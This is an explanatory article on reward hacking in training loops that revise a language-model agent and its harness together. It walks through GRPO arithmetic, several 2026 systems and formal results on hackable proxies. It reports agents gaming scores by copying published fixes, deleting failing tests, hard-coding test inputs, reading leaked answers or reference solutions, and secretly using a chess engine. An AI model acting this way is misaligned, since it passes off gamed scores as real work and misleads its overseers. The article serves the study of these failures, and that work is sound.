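# Reward hacking when an AI agent and its training harness are revised in one loop

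## Agents, harnesses and training on a single score

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises an AI system's score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It takes a newer form in systems that train a language model to act as an agent and, in the same loop, revise the software around the model: its prompts and tools, the diagnostics used to judge training runs, and sometimes the code that computes the reward. The same score may then determine both what the model learns and which version of the software is kept.

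### One coding agent, many attempts

Suppose a company wants a model that repairs software. Each training task is a snapshot of a project and a description of a fault in it. A language model only produces text, so other software has to run the commands in that text and return the results. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated training from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, describes a typical attempt, in which the model searches the files, edits code, runs tests, reads the error messages, and submits a solution only after many turns.

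The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt, including all its actions and tool results. When the agent submits, an evaluator gives the rollout a numerical score. For coding tasks, the evaluator is mostly a test suite. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's account of training a family of agent models, describes two kinds of test. The first kind must fail on the broken code and pass after the repair. The second must pass both before and after, to catch a repair that breaks something else.

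That number is the proxy score. The true objective is what the designers want done, in this case a working repair, whether or not the score captures it. The two can easily differ. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, tests may overlook required behaviour, reject valid solutions, or give different results on different runs of the same code. The score can also include more than tests. The final reward that Chen and colleagues report for software repair gives weight 1.0 to hidden-test correctness, 0.1 to following instructions (as judged by a second model), 0.1 to searching before editing and 0.15 to testing after editing. Because these terms are added together, a rollout can in principle earn the small bonuses without fixing anything.

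### How a score becomes an update

Many of these systems learn with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect and compares each result with the prediction. GRPO drops the second model and compares rollouts with each other. The policy attempts the same task several times, the evaluator scores each attempt, and each rollout *i* with reward $r_i$ gets an advantage

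$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Every token (word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in the rollout gets that same advantage. Training then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less so. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift away from a reference copy of the model.

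Take a group of four. The task is to fix a bug in pytest, a testing tool for the Python language. Three rollouts search, edit, and fail the tests. In the fourth, the agent installs a newer release of pytest, reads the source and copies out the fix that its developers have since published. *MiMo-V2.6* documents an agent doing this on a pytest task. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √0.1875, or about 0.433. So the exploit gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each honest failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. (This divides by the group size inside the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it. Dividing by the group size minus one gives +1.5 and −0.5.)

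Training then makes every step of the fourth rollout more probable, including harmless file searches, and every step of the other three less probable, including any sound diagnosis they contained. An honest repair would have received the same +1.73, because the formula has no term for why a reward was high.

| Rollouts with reward 1, out of 4 | Advantage of each | Advantage of each rollout with reward 0 |
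|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

When rewards are only 0 or 1 and a share *p* of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1 − p)/p), so rare successes weigh heavily. With 64 rollouts, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, a lone success would get +7.94. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a known bias of dividing by the standard deviation, but notes that removing it would give less weight to tasks that only a few attempts solve, which may be valuable to learn from. The few successes on those tasks may also be exploits.

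The first and last rows of the table are dead groups, in which all four rewards are equal. Every numerator is then zero, and so is every advantage. (The standard deviation is also zero, so Chen and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Dead groups contribute nothing to learning, so Chen and colleagues remove them before the update. Such groups are common where success is rare. Even after Chen and colleagues replaced pass-or-fail rewards with partial credit in competitive programming, about 31% of groups still had almost no spread in their rewards.

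Dead groups, in which all four rollouts get the same score, matter for reward hacking in two ways. First, a group of four failures gives the policy no training signal, but if one rollout scores higher by using an exploit, training strongly reinforces that exploit. On the hardest tasks, the group contains no legitimate success to reinforce as well. Second, once all four rollouts use the exploit, their scores are equal again, and the comparison no longer pushes the policy in any direction, including away from the exploit.

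*MiMo-V2.6* sets the reward of a confirmed hack to zero and then recomputes the group's statistics. In the pytest example, that leaves a dead group. If one of the other three rollouts had succeeded honestly, it and the exploit would each have had an advantage of +1.00 before the correction. Afterwards, the honest repair would have +1.73 and the exploit −0.58. Confirming the hack requires evidence from outside the score.

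### The harness

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic large language model (LLM) as an LLM plus a harness. The harness is the code around the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as the part that controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, when validation runs and when the work may stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists typical parts, including a catalogue of tools, a context manager that condenses the history, a memory, the loop of reasoning, acting and observing, and a verifier that checks whether the agent did the task rather than relying on the model's own report.

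Those definitions fit an agent at work. When an agent is in training, the term also covers the training machinery, so the harness is everything outside the model that determines what it sees, what it can do and how its work is scored. The task-side harness operates while the agent works and contains the prompts, memory, tools and control flow. The training-side harness contains the reward code, the filters that discard dead groups, the diagnostics and the rules for choosing between trained versions. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction but call the task-side harness "inference-side".

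For reward hacking, the more important distinction is between components that guide the work, such as a prompt that recommends searching before editing, and components that score it, such as a hidden test suite. A bad guiding component usually makes the agent do worse and lowers the score, so somebody notices, whereas a bad scoring component can raise the score. A component's location doesn't reliably show which kind it is, since tests that the agent can run while it works both guide and score. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) therefore classifies harness operations by function: executing a version, evaluating its output, selecting which version to keep, recording results, and propagating versions or memory into the next round.

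Instructions have little effect in training when the reward does not measure whether the model follows them. *MiMo-V2.6* avoids training on commercial-style harnesses partly for this reason, since they include instructions that a policy learning from the task reward can ignore. It instead builds minimal harnesses with a system prompt, tools and context management.

### Hacking, tampering, bugs and overfitting

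Reward hacking means raising the proxy score in a way that does not serve, or harms, the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in terms of a proxy reward and a true one. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes from machine learning, gives the example of a cleaning robot that could hide things in the wrong cabinets because its reward depends on visible clutter.

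Copying the pytest fix doesn't change the scoring process. An agent might instead tamper with the reward by deleting the failing tests, the example in *IMPOSSIBLEBENCH*, a benchmark of test exploitation. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, which excludes merely gaming a reward function. It divides tampering into changing the function that computes the reward and changing the information that function receives.

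Usage varies, but *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses reward hacking as the general term and names gaming and tampering as its two sources. A more accurate reward can in principle fix gaming, while preventing tampering requires protecting the software and hardware that produce the reward. Wang and colleagues extend the idea to harness tampering, which is any edit to the harness that compromises the integrity of results.

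The border is not always sharp. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) is about models that manipulate users into giving good ratings. The user could be described as part of the scoring process or as a flawed judge whom the model exploits. The paper settles on the term "feedback gaming" but concedes that the mathematics allows either description.

An honest bug is an error in the evaluator that no behaviour exploits. When Chen and colleagues trained on competitive programming, many outputs got zero reward because of a format check or a length limit, not because the code failed. The researchers fixed the output format before changing the reward. Bugs can also give too much reward. If a faulty test passes a wrong patch by luck, the patch gets the same advantage as a correct one, and training makes whatever triggered the fault more common. Eventually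 the policy is exploiting the bug, even though the evaluator hasn't changed.

Overfitting is harder to separate from reward hacking. A solution overfits when it suits the cases used to build it but does worse on new ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests of single features, then ran hidden tests that combine the same features. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering separately, and the hidden tests use them in a single query. The paper defines the "reward hacking gap" as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. This gap includes a 2,900-line "compiler" that looks up memorised test inputs, which is clearly hacking, but also programs whose features work alone and fail together, which could be ordinary unfinished engineering. Weaker models had larger gaps,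 which fits unfinished engineering at least as well as hacking.

AI judges also disagree about whether reading leaked answers counts as hacking. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of synthetic prediction task with planted shortcuts that raise the public test score but fail on hidden data. In one kind, the labels are coin flips, so any real gain has to come from fitting the public answers. Agents often read those answers. Prasad and colleagues told their two AI judges not to count reading alone as a hack if the submitted solution did not incorporate the leaked answers and scored near chance on hidden data. One judge found hacking in 11.7% of runs on this kind of task and the other in 21.0%, by far the weakest agreement in the study.

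### When is it cheating?

The underlying question in these borderline cases is what the task was. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a chess engine and found that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 often hacked the game by default. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang reran a later chess test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in November 2026. The prompt described the test as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" against top chess programs, and only a win scored. Astra used the Stockfish chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output.

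Hoang doubted that this was plainly cheating, since a model that OpenAI trained to use tools could take "your ability" to include the tools at hand. So he linked the phrase to a short definition, which said that ability meant working things out through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, and did not mention engines. Astra read the definition at the start of all five games, never used the engine, and lost every time. Hoang then tried 41 shorter wordings and retested the best five in ten games each. Astra used the engine in one game of ten when "your ability" was changed to "your own reasoning", and in three of ten when the definition read only "Your own knowledge."

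The experiment is small, with one model and one game, and zero in five is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%. The difference from 20 of 20 is still large, and the ten-game retests show a difference in the same direction. The implications for the original runs are less clear, because a model that complies with a clear rule may or may not have been misreading the vague one. Hoang also grants that a test of chess ability reasonably implies choosing one's own moves. The commenter Brendan Long objected that users cannot try every phrasing of a request to find the one that works, and need to know beforehand that the system will do what they meant.

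Clearer wording also did much less in trials by Prasad and colleagues, half of which included an explicit rule against leakage, duplicates and similar shortcuts. Across seven agents, the hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0% with the rule. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked more often under the rule. Ambiguous wording can't explain the hacking runs in which a further AI judge found signs that the agent had recognised the problem, for example by naming the shortcut. For six of the seven agents, these made up at least 88% of hacking runs.

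Some writers would not call the chess games reward hacking. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* sets out one sense in which the term describes a relation between a model, the reward that trained it and the true reward, so nobody can diagnose it from behaviour alone. In a training loop the reward is on record, but the designers still have to say what they wanted. Looking up the published pytest fix would be good work for a programmer, but it is a hack in *MiMo-V2.6* because the task was to derive the repair from the bug report and the assigned copy of the code, and the developers added explicit instructions against retrieving existing solutions.

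## How a policy and its harness are revised in one loop

In the pytest example, each update changed only the policy. The tools, the tests and the reward code stayed as the developers had left them. A co-evolving loop adds a second cycle, in which an AI agent reads the results of a batch of rollouts or a whole training run and then edits the harness. The next rollouts run under the edited version.

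Two systems from June 2026 revise a policy and its harness in one loop, but in different ways. EvoTrainer edits the machinery that trains and evaluates the policy, one training run at a time. HarnessX uses the same rollouts to edit the software the policy works through and to update the policy's weights.

### EvoTrainer: an agent proposes and a human approves

The editor in EvoTrainer is a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Chen and colleagues call the trainer agent. It can read the project's files, run commands, inspect the records of earlier runs and search for outside papers and code. Humans supply the task, the data, the computers and some initial instructions. The loop then goes as follows:

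1. The trainer agent takes the current baseline version and creates several branches, each in its own copy of the code. A branch may change the reward, the filters, the choice of training data, the rollout settings, the optimiser or the policy's use of tools. By default each branch changes one thing, so that a different result has one likely cause.
2. A human approves the launch, and each branch trains a policy. The run leaves behind metrics, rollouts, configuration files, logs and a record of the code changes.
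3. The trainer agent reads these artifacts and diagnoses why the version did better or worse.
4. If the existing measurements cannot explain the outcome or justify a next step, the trainer agent writes new ones, such as the share of dead groups or the turn at which the policy first edits a file.
5. The trainer agent recommends keeping, dropping, reverting or merging each branch, and a human confirms. A promoted branch becomes the next baseline. Failed branches stay in memory as evidence about what not to try.

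A person approves launches and promotions, but the trainer agent revises the diagnostics without approval. The person who confirms a promotion therefore relies partly on measurements that the trainer agent chose.

In the software-repair run with a 9-billion-parameter model (SWE-9B), the model solved 30.19% of 77 test tasks before any reinforcement learning, averaged over eight attempts at each. For the first three versions, the trainer agent mostly adapted published recipes and compared validation scores, and the model reached 31.04%, 32.89% and 33.33%. For version 4, the trainer agent redesigned the reward, adding the bonuses for searching before editing and testing after editing, and the score rose to 36.30%. Versions 5 to 7 did worse, so the trainer agent went back to version 4.

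Half of version 4's rollout groups were still dead. The trainer agent tested a remedy by rescoring stored rollouts with an added term for following instructions. Of the dead groups, 45% regained some spread in their rewards. That would cut the dead share from 50% to 27.5%, the figure Chen and colleagues report for version 8. Version 8 added the term and reached 38.16%.

As a side effect, this remedy can leave the policy learning from the bonuses alone on tasks it cannot yet solve. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the size of a bonus cancels out when nothing else in the group varies. Suppose four rollouts all fail the hidden tests and one of them earns a bonus of 0.1. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so that rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, exactly what a lone correct repair would get. EvoTrainer also filters out groups with little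 spread, so some of these groups never reach the update.

Chen and colleagues kept the agent's tools, the interaction protocol and the hidden tests fixed for all the methods they compared on software repair. The reward that trains the policy could be revised throughout.

### HarnessX: one buffer, two updates

*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds a harness from small replaceable pieces of code, which run at set moments such as just before a tool call. A meta-agent, Claude Opus 4.6, edits the pieces. In the co-evolution experiments the policy is Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. One iteration has seven steps:

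1. The current policy attempts a batch of tasks under the current harness, and the system records every model turn, tool call and tool result.
2. A fixed verifier gives each rollout a reward.
3. The scored rollouts go into a shared buffer, with a label for the harness version that produced them. The oldest rollouts drop out when the buffer is full.
4. The meta-agent looks through the buffer for places where the harness fails and proposes an edit, which takes effect only if it passes a critic model and a set of automatic checks.
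5. The system stores the probability that the policy gave to each token it wrote in the new rollouts.
6. GRPO updates the policy's weights from the same buffer.
7. The next iteration starts with the new policy and the new harness.

The harness edit and the weight update use the same data, but neither depends on the other's output until the next iteration. Sharing the data saves time and compute, because the weight update needs no rollouts beyond those that harness editing already uses. Rollouts are the slow, compute-heavy part of training an agent, since the model has to generate text, call tools and wait for results over many turns.

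Ordinary GRPO compares attempts by one policy under one harness. HarnessX uses cross-harness GRPO, which groups all the buffered attempts at a task, regardless of which harness version and policy checkpoint produced them. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools, the system makes two attempts per task in each round and keeps the attempts from four rounds, so a full group has eight attempts.

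In a smaller group of four, two attempts under an older harness both fail and two under a newer one both succeed. If each pair were its own group, its rewards would be identical and every advantage would be zero. Together the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. The policy then learns from a difference that the harness edit made.

The harness versions may have different prompts and tools, so the system computes each token's probability in the context supplied by the rollout's own harness. To account for rollouts from earlier checkpoints, it uses the ratio of the token's current probability to the one stored in step 5, clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2.

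Pooling only works if a given reward means the same thing under every harness version. Suppose four rollouts are equally good, but two get a reward of 0.5 and two get 0.7 because their harness came with a verifier that gives higher scores. Their advantages would be −1, −1, +1 and +1, and training would favour the last two even though they are no better. HarnessX therefore holds the verifier fixed.

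It's less clear how much "fixed" covers. The paper lists nine dimensions of a harness, including evaluation and reward, and reports that the meta-agent's edits span all nine. Presumably the meta-agent can change the agent's internal checks but not the benchmark's own verifier. A fixed verifier can still be wrong, and if it rewards a wrong answer, it does so under every version of the harness.

### One harness or several

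HarnessX replaces its harness whenever an edit passes (an optional mode keeps several variants). *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of up to eight harnesses and trains one policy on rollouts from across the pool. A separate proposer, Claude Opus 4.7, reads the policy's successes and failures and rewrites harness code, which can include the prompt, the parser, the tool handlers or the main loop. The proposer also receives an archive of earlier versions with their accuracy and token use, which informs its proposals but does not determine which harnesses stay in use.

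CoHARL compares a rollout only with others on the same task under the same harness. If an edit makes every attempt at a task succeed with equal reward, that group of attempts doesn't update the weights. HarnessX would compare the same attempts with older failures and reinforce the successes. The edit still affects training in CoHARL, because a scheduler sends more rollouts to harnesses that score well.

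*HarnessForge* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) also keeps several harnesses but gives each one its own policy through an adapter, a small set of added weights. A meta-agent, GPT-5.5, edits the planning, action and memory parts of each harness. Two harnesses survive each round, and their adapters then train on the successful rollouts from the selection trials. In the main experiments, the adapters learn by imitating these rollouts, without reinforcement learning. The same success signal helps rank the harnesses and determines which rollouts are used for training, so a false success can both raise a harness's rank and enter its adapter's training data.

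### What an edit must achieve

HarnessAdapt-RL, the system in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), has an explicit rule for accepting harness changes. GPT-5.6 Sol proposes new tools and hooks, which are pieces of code that give the policy feedback while it works. The current harness and the candidate then each run on the same 46 tasks with four rollouts per task, or 184 rollouts per harness. The system compares their pass rates and their "trainable rates", the share of rollouts that GRPO can learn from. The trainable rate excludes rollouts that hit a length limit and any groups that give GRPO no learning signal once those rollouts are removed. The candidate stays if at least one rate rises and neither falls.

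One proposed hook prompted the policy to compare its patch with the task requirements. It raised the pass rate by 2.7% in relative terms but lowered the trainable rate by 7.0%, so the system rejected it. The acceptance rule includes no test of statistical significance, so one extra pass in 184 rollouts is enough for an edit to be accepted if the trainable rate doesn't fall. The paper acknowledges that noise and repeated search can affect which edits the system keeps.

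HarnessForge compares candidates on answer quality, token use and latency. It looks for those that no rival beats on one measure without losing on another, so a harness may survive because it uses fewer tokens rather than because it gives better answers. In CoHARL's software tasks, a new harness only has to pass a structural check to enter the pool. Its place there depends on an average of $(r - b_x)w_x$, where $r$ is the task reward, $b_x$ is the usual success rate on task $x$ and $w_x$ is a weight for difficulty. The scheduler subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the harness is used more.

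All these rules favour edits that improve a score, which is a reasonable test for a tool or a prompt but a bad one for the scoring itself, since the easiest way to raise scores is to mark more generously. HarnessRL, by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), deals with this problem directly because it edits its own scoring criteria. It trains models on open-ended tasks such as writing, role-play and medical questions, where a judge model marks each response against a list of weighted criteria. The loop can change the tasks the policy practises on, the guidance it gets during rollouts, and the criteria and their weights, but the judge model stays frozen.

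Before it accepts an edit to the guidance or a correction to the criteria, HarnessRL measures the effect on the current policy:

- New guidance must raise the group's average score by between 10.2 and 28.0 points out of 100.
- A correction to a criterion that rewards something superficial must lower the average score of the existing responses by between 3.1 and 28.0 points. Any rewritten criterion must also still separate some responses from others.

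The lower limits are set at the 95th percentile of the variation that appears when nothing has changed. Lower scores don't guarantee better criteria. Three annotators checked 200 accepted changes to the criteria and judged, by majority vote, that 82.5% addressed the problem the system had diagnosed. The same frozen model, gemma-4-31B-it, serves as judge, proposer and critic, so its blind spots could carry over between roles.

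In CoHARL, a harness edit can change which groups of rollouts the policy learns from, even though the evaluator is fixed. Before each update, CoHARL discards groups whose rollouts all have the same filtering score, and the harness supplies that score. In the original harness, the score is the share of tests that pass, but some later versions include bonuses for procedure.

| System | What the loop can edit | Who edits | What admits an edit | Can the scoring change? |
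|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoTrainer | Training recipe, reward code, filters, diagnostics | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Scores and diagnosis, with human confirmation for promotions; diagnostics need no approval | Training reward: yes. Hidden tests: no |
| HarnessX | Prompts, tools, memory, control flow and other parts | Claude Opus 4.6 | A critic model and automatic checks | Verifier fixed during co-evolution |
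| CoHARL | Code of the task-side harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | For software tasks, a structural check, then ranking by reward adjusted for difficulty | Evaluator: no. Filtering score: yes |
| HarnessRL | Task sampling, guidance, scoring criteria | gemma-4-31B-it | Higher scores for guidance, lower scores for corrected criteria, repeated saturation for sampling | Criteria and weights: yes. Judge model: no |
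| HarnessAdapt-RL | Tools and hooks, plus temporary written guidance | GPT-5.6 Sol; GLM-5.3-Flash writes the guidance | For tools and hooks, a rise in pass rate or trainable rate, with no fall in either | No |
| HarnessForge | Planning, action and memory | GPT-5.5 | Trade-off between quality, token cost and latency | Not among the editable parts |

In all six systems, the model that edits the harness is separate from the policy being trained. In HASE, another 2026 system, the policy also writes the harness edits.

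### What the loops gain

EvoTrainer reached 38.16% on SWE-9B, compared with 33.77% for the best training recipe that human engineers on the same team developed with the same data and code. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 2.61 to 6.34 points. Across its software experiments, EvoTrainer used about a third fewer GPU-hours than the human engineers, roughly 92,800 against 140,000. The trainer agent also used 400 million tokens for its own reasoning across all domains.

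A score-only loop, AutoResearch, reached 33.33% on SWE-9B. EvoTrainer's version 3 had the same score, and the paper notes that AutoResearch matched the ceiling of EvoTrainer's early score-driven phase, so the two figures may not be independent evidence. In competitive programming, AutoResearch finished at 45.51%, below the untrained model's 46.71%.

| EvoTrainer experiment | EvoTrainer | Human-engineered | Difference (95% interval) |
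|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, 9B model | 38.16 | 33.77 | +4.39 (+2.61 to +6.34) |
| Software repair, 4B model | 31.49 | 31.17 | +0.32 (−1.46 to +2.11) |
| Mathematics | 79.49 | 76.60 | +2.88 (+1.12 to +4.81) |
| Competitive programming | 51.29 | 50.71 | +0.57 (−0.18 to +1.34) |

With the 4B model and in competitive programming, EvoTrainer was statistically level with the human engineers, which is useful if it saves their time. But the intervals only reflect variation between test tasks. Each version was trained with a single seed, so how much the scores would vary between runs of the same recipe is unknown. The successive SWE-9B versions were also scored on the same 77 tasks as the final result. Some of the gain may therefore come from selecting versions that happened to do well on those tasks, although the human reference is also the best of several versions.

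CoHARL tests more directly whether it helps to change the task-side harness and the policy together, which EvoTrainer's results don't show. It uses 110 software tasks that date from after its training data. The starting agent solved 17.3% of them. Training only the policy raised this to 20.3%, searching only for a better harness raised it to 21.2%, and doing both raised it to 27.6%. In a shorter comparison with equal training budgets, the full method solved 28 tasks, searching for a harness first and training afterwards solved 25, and alternating between the policy and a single harness solved 21. These are single training runs, so a gap of three tasks is weak evidence of a real difference.

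When both the policy and the harness were revised, HarnessX peaked at 41.7% on GAIA, compared with 37.4% when only the harness changed. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it peaked at 54.0%, compared with 49.0%. The gain is about four or five tasks on each benchmark. There was no comparison with training the policy alone, and all the scores come from the tasks used for evolution. Editing the harness alone sometimes helped much more. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, it raised the same small model's score from 53.0% to 97.0%, again on the tasks used for evolution.

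HarnessAdapt-RL averaged 44.9% over three software benchmarks, while ordinary GRPO averaged 35.3% with twice as many training rollouts. Each configuration had one training run. HarnessForge beat GRPO 76% to 64% on a set of film-database tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model, but lost 42.0% to 43.3% on one of its two question-answering sets.

Wang and colleagues trained every HarnessRL configuration with three seeds, which makes their comparison more reliable. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 64.5 on held-out tasks, against 61.5 for the strongest rival and 57.8 for GRPO with fixed criteria. Without the critic that measures each edit, the average fell to 59.5, so most of the gain over GRPO depended on selecting edits carefully. At the end of training, the reward's ordering agreed with a stronger judge's on only 48.9% of response pairs, though this was up from 38.4% under GRPO.

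### How a gamed score spreads

These loops are efficient because they use the same score to update the policy's weights, choose the next version, and guide edits to the harness. If the score rises for the wrong reason, the error can affect all three, and later versions inherit the harness edits.

A gamed rollout changes the weights as in the pytest example, but a shared buffer can keep it in training for longer. In the HarnessX experiments, the system keeps rollouts for four rounds and trains on the whole buffer for five steps per round, so a gamed rollout can contribute to 20 updates. If a harness edit made the exploit possible, cross-harness GRPO will also compare the gamed successes with honest failures under older harness versions, and favour the exploit. Removing what the policy has already learned from the edit takes an earlier checkpoint or further training, because reverting the edit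 changes only the harness.

Selection can spread the effects of a gamed score even when the weights are sound. An early SWE-9B version in EvoTrainer scored 48.80% because the policy could read reference solutions in the code's history, and 31.04% without that access. A rule that promoted the highest score would have chosen this version. Even version 8 reached only 38.16%, so no later version on the promoted path would have displaced it. In CoHARL, a harness with an inflated score would get more rollouts. The score could also continue to influence the proposer after the harness had left the pool, because the archive keeps historical scores instead of measuring old versions again.

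The next editor starts from the accepted harness, so later changes may build on a faulty part or work around it. HarnessX's automatic checks reject edits that break a task the agent had previously solved. If the agent solved that task through an exploit, the checks can reject an edit that removes the exploit. In EvoTrainer, the trainer agent developed a filter for low-variance groups in software repair, then reused it in mathematics and competitive programming, where scores improved. A faulty reward term or diagnostic could be carried over to other domains in the same way.

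## Why optimisation finds the gap between score and goal

A faulty score does harm only when training or selection finds the fault. A score with no faults would prevent this. Skalse and colleagues worked out that, outside some narrow cases, such a score has to rank every possible policy exactly as the true objective does.

### Scores that no policy can hack

Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average, with later rewards possibly counting for less. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

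$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the score and lowers the true value. If the set contains no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy can give the same score to a good policy and a bad one. For example, a constant reward is always unhackable, but it is useless for choosing between policies.

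Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

Even the first proxy fails once the robot can randomise its actions. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, and another always cleans only the kitchen. Their proxy scores are 0.5 and 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

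Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any finite environment, two non-constant rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies (those that choose actions with probabilities) only if they put all policies in the same order. The proof uses the fact that $J$ sums the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Small changes to a stochastic policy can shift those frequencies in every direction the environment permits. If two weighted sums don't increase in the same direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other.

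It doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets still leave room for small shifts in every direction. But any finite set that contains at least two policies with different behaviour has a non-constant proxy that differs from the true reward and is still unhackable. The deterministic policies of a finite environment form such a set, which is why the robot's first proxy worked.

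A co-evolving loop both selects from finite sets of policies and trains a stochastic policy by gradient updates. When it chooses between four trained versions, a rough benchmark may well rank them without reversing the true order of any pair. But the result for finite sets guarantees only that some imperfect proxy is safe, which needn't be the one in use, and every round brings new candidates. Between selections, gradient updates adjust the policy in small steps. The theorem for stochastic policies doesn't strictly cover a neural network, because its weights are shared across states and it can't vary its behaviour in each state independently. Editing the agent's tools also changes the environment, and a pair of rewards that was unhackable in the old environment may not be in the new one.

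This definition is very strict, because a proxy is hackable if it reverses the true reward's ranking of even one pair of policies, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to reach it. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, which starts from a base policy under which the proxy correlates with the true reward. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses this definition.

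The looser definition seems too lenient for choosing between versions of an agent. The EvoTrainer version that could read reference solutions gained almost 18 points from them, but without them it still scored slightly above the untrained model. If that lower score represents true reward, this version was better than the untrained model, so the looser definition would not count it as hacking.

### Where the true reward turns down

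The theorem shows that harmful changes exist, but training might never make them. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric account of when training does make them. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, it predicts that as training increases the proxy reward, the true reward first rises and then falls.

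A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. In a finite environment, the possible points fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's value depends on how far its point lies in that direction. The angle between the directions of the proxy reward and the true reward measures how much the two disagree, and when it is zero, they rank all policies identically.

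Most training methods roughly follow the steepest path, which at first runs straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid and turns to follow it in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

In a small example with invented numbers, each policy is a point $(u, v)$, with neither coordinate negative and $u + v$ at most 3. The true reward is $u$ and the proxy is $u + 2v$, so the angle between their gradients is about 63 degrees. The path of steepest proxy increase from (0, 0) leads to (1, 2), where the proxy is 5 and the true reward is 1. At that point $u + v$ has reached its limit, and the proxy can rise further only if the policy gives up $u$ for $v$. At (0, 3) the proxy is 6 and the true reward is back to 0.

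The proxy rises more slowly after the turn, which gives some warning. It gains 2.24 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.71 on the second. Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule for early stopping. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is known to be at most $\theta$, training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times the gain per unit in the proxy's own direction. In the example, the threshold is 0.894 × 2.24 = 2. The first stretch is above it and the second is below, so training stops at (1, 2).

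The rule guarantees that the true reward never falls, provided the true reward is within the angle $\theta$ of the proxy. However, it can stop training too early. If the true reward were $u + 1.5v$, which is only 7 degrees from the proxy, continuing to (0, 3) would raise it from 4 to 4.5, but with $\theta$ set at 63 degrees the rule would stop before then. An overconfident bound can let training run too long. With a bound of 10 degrees, the threshold would be 0.39, and the rule would let training continue all the way to (0, 3).

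Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Early stopping prevented every fall but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

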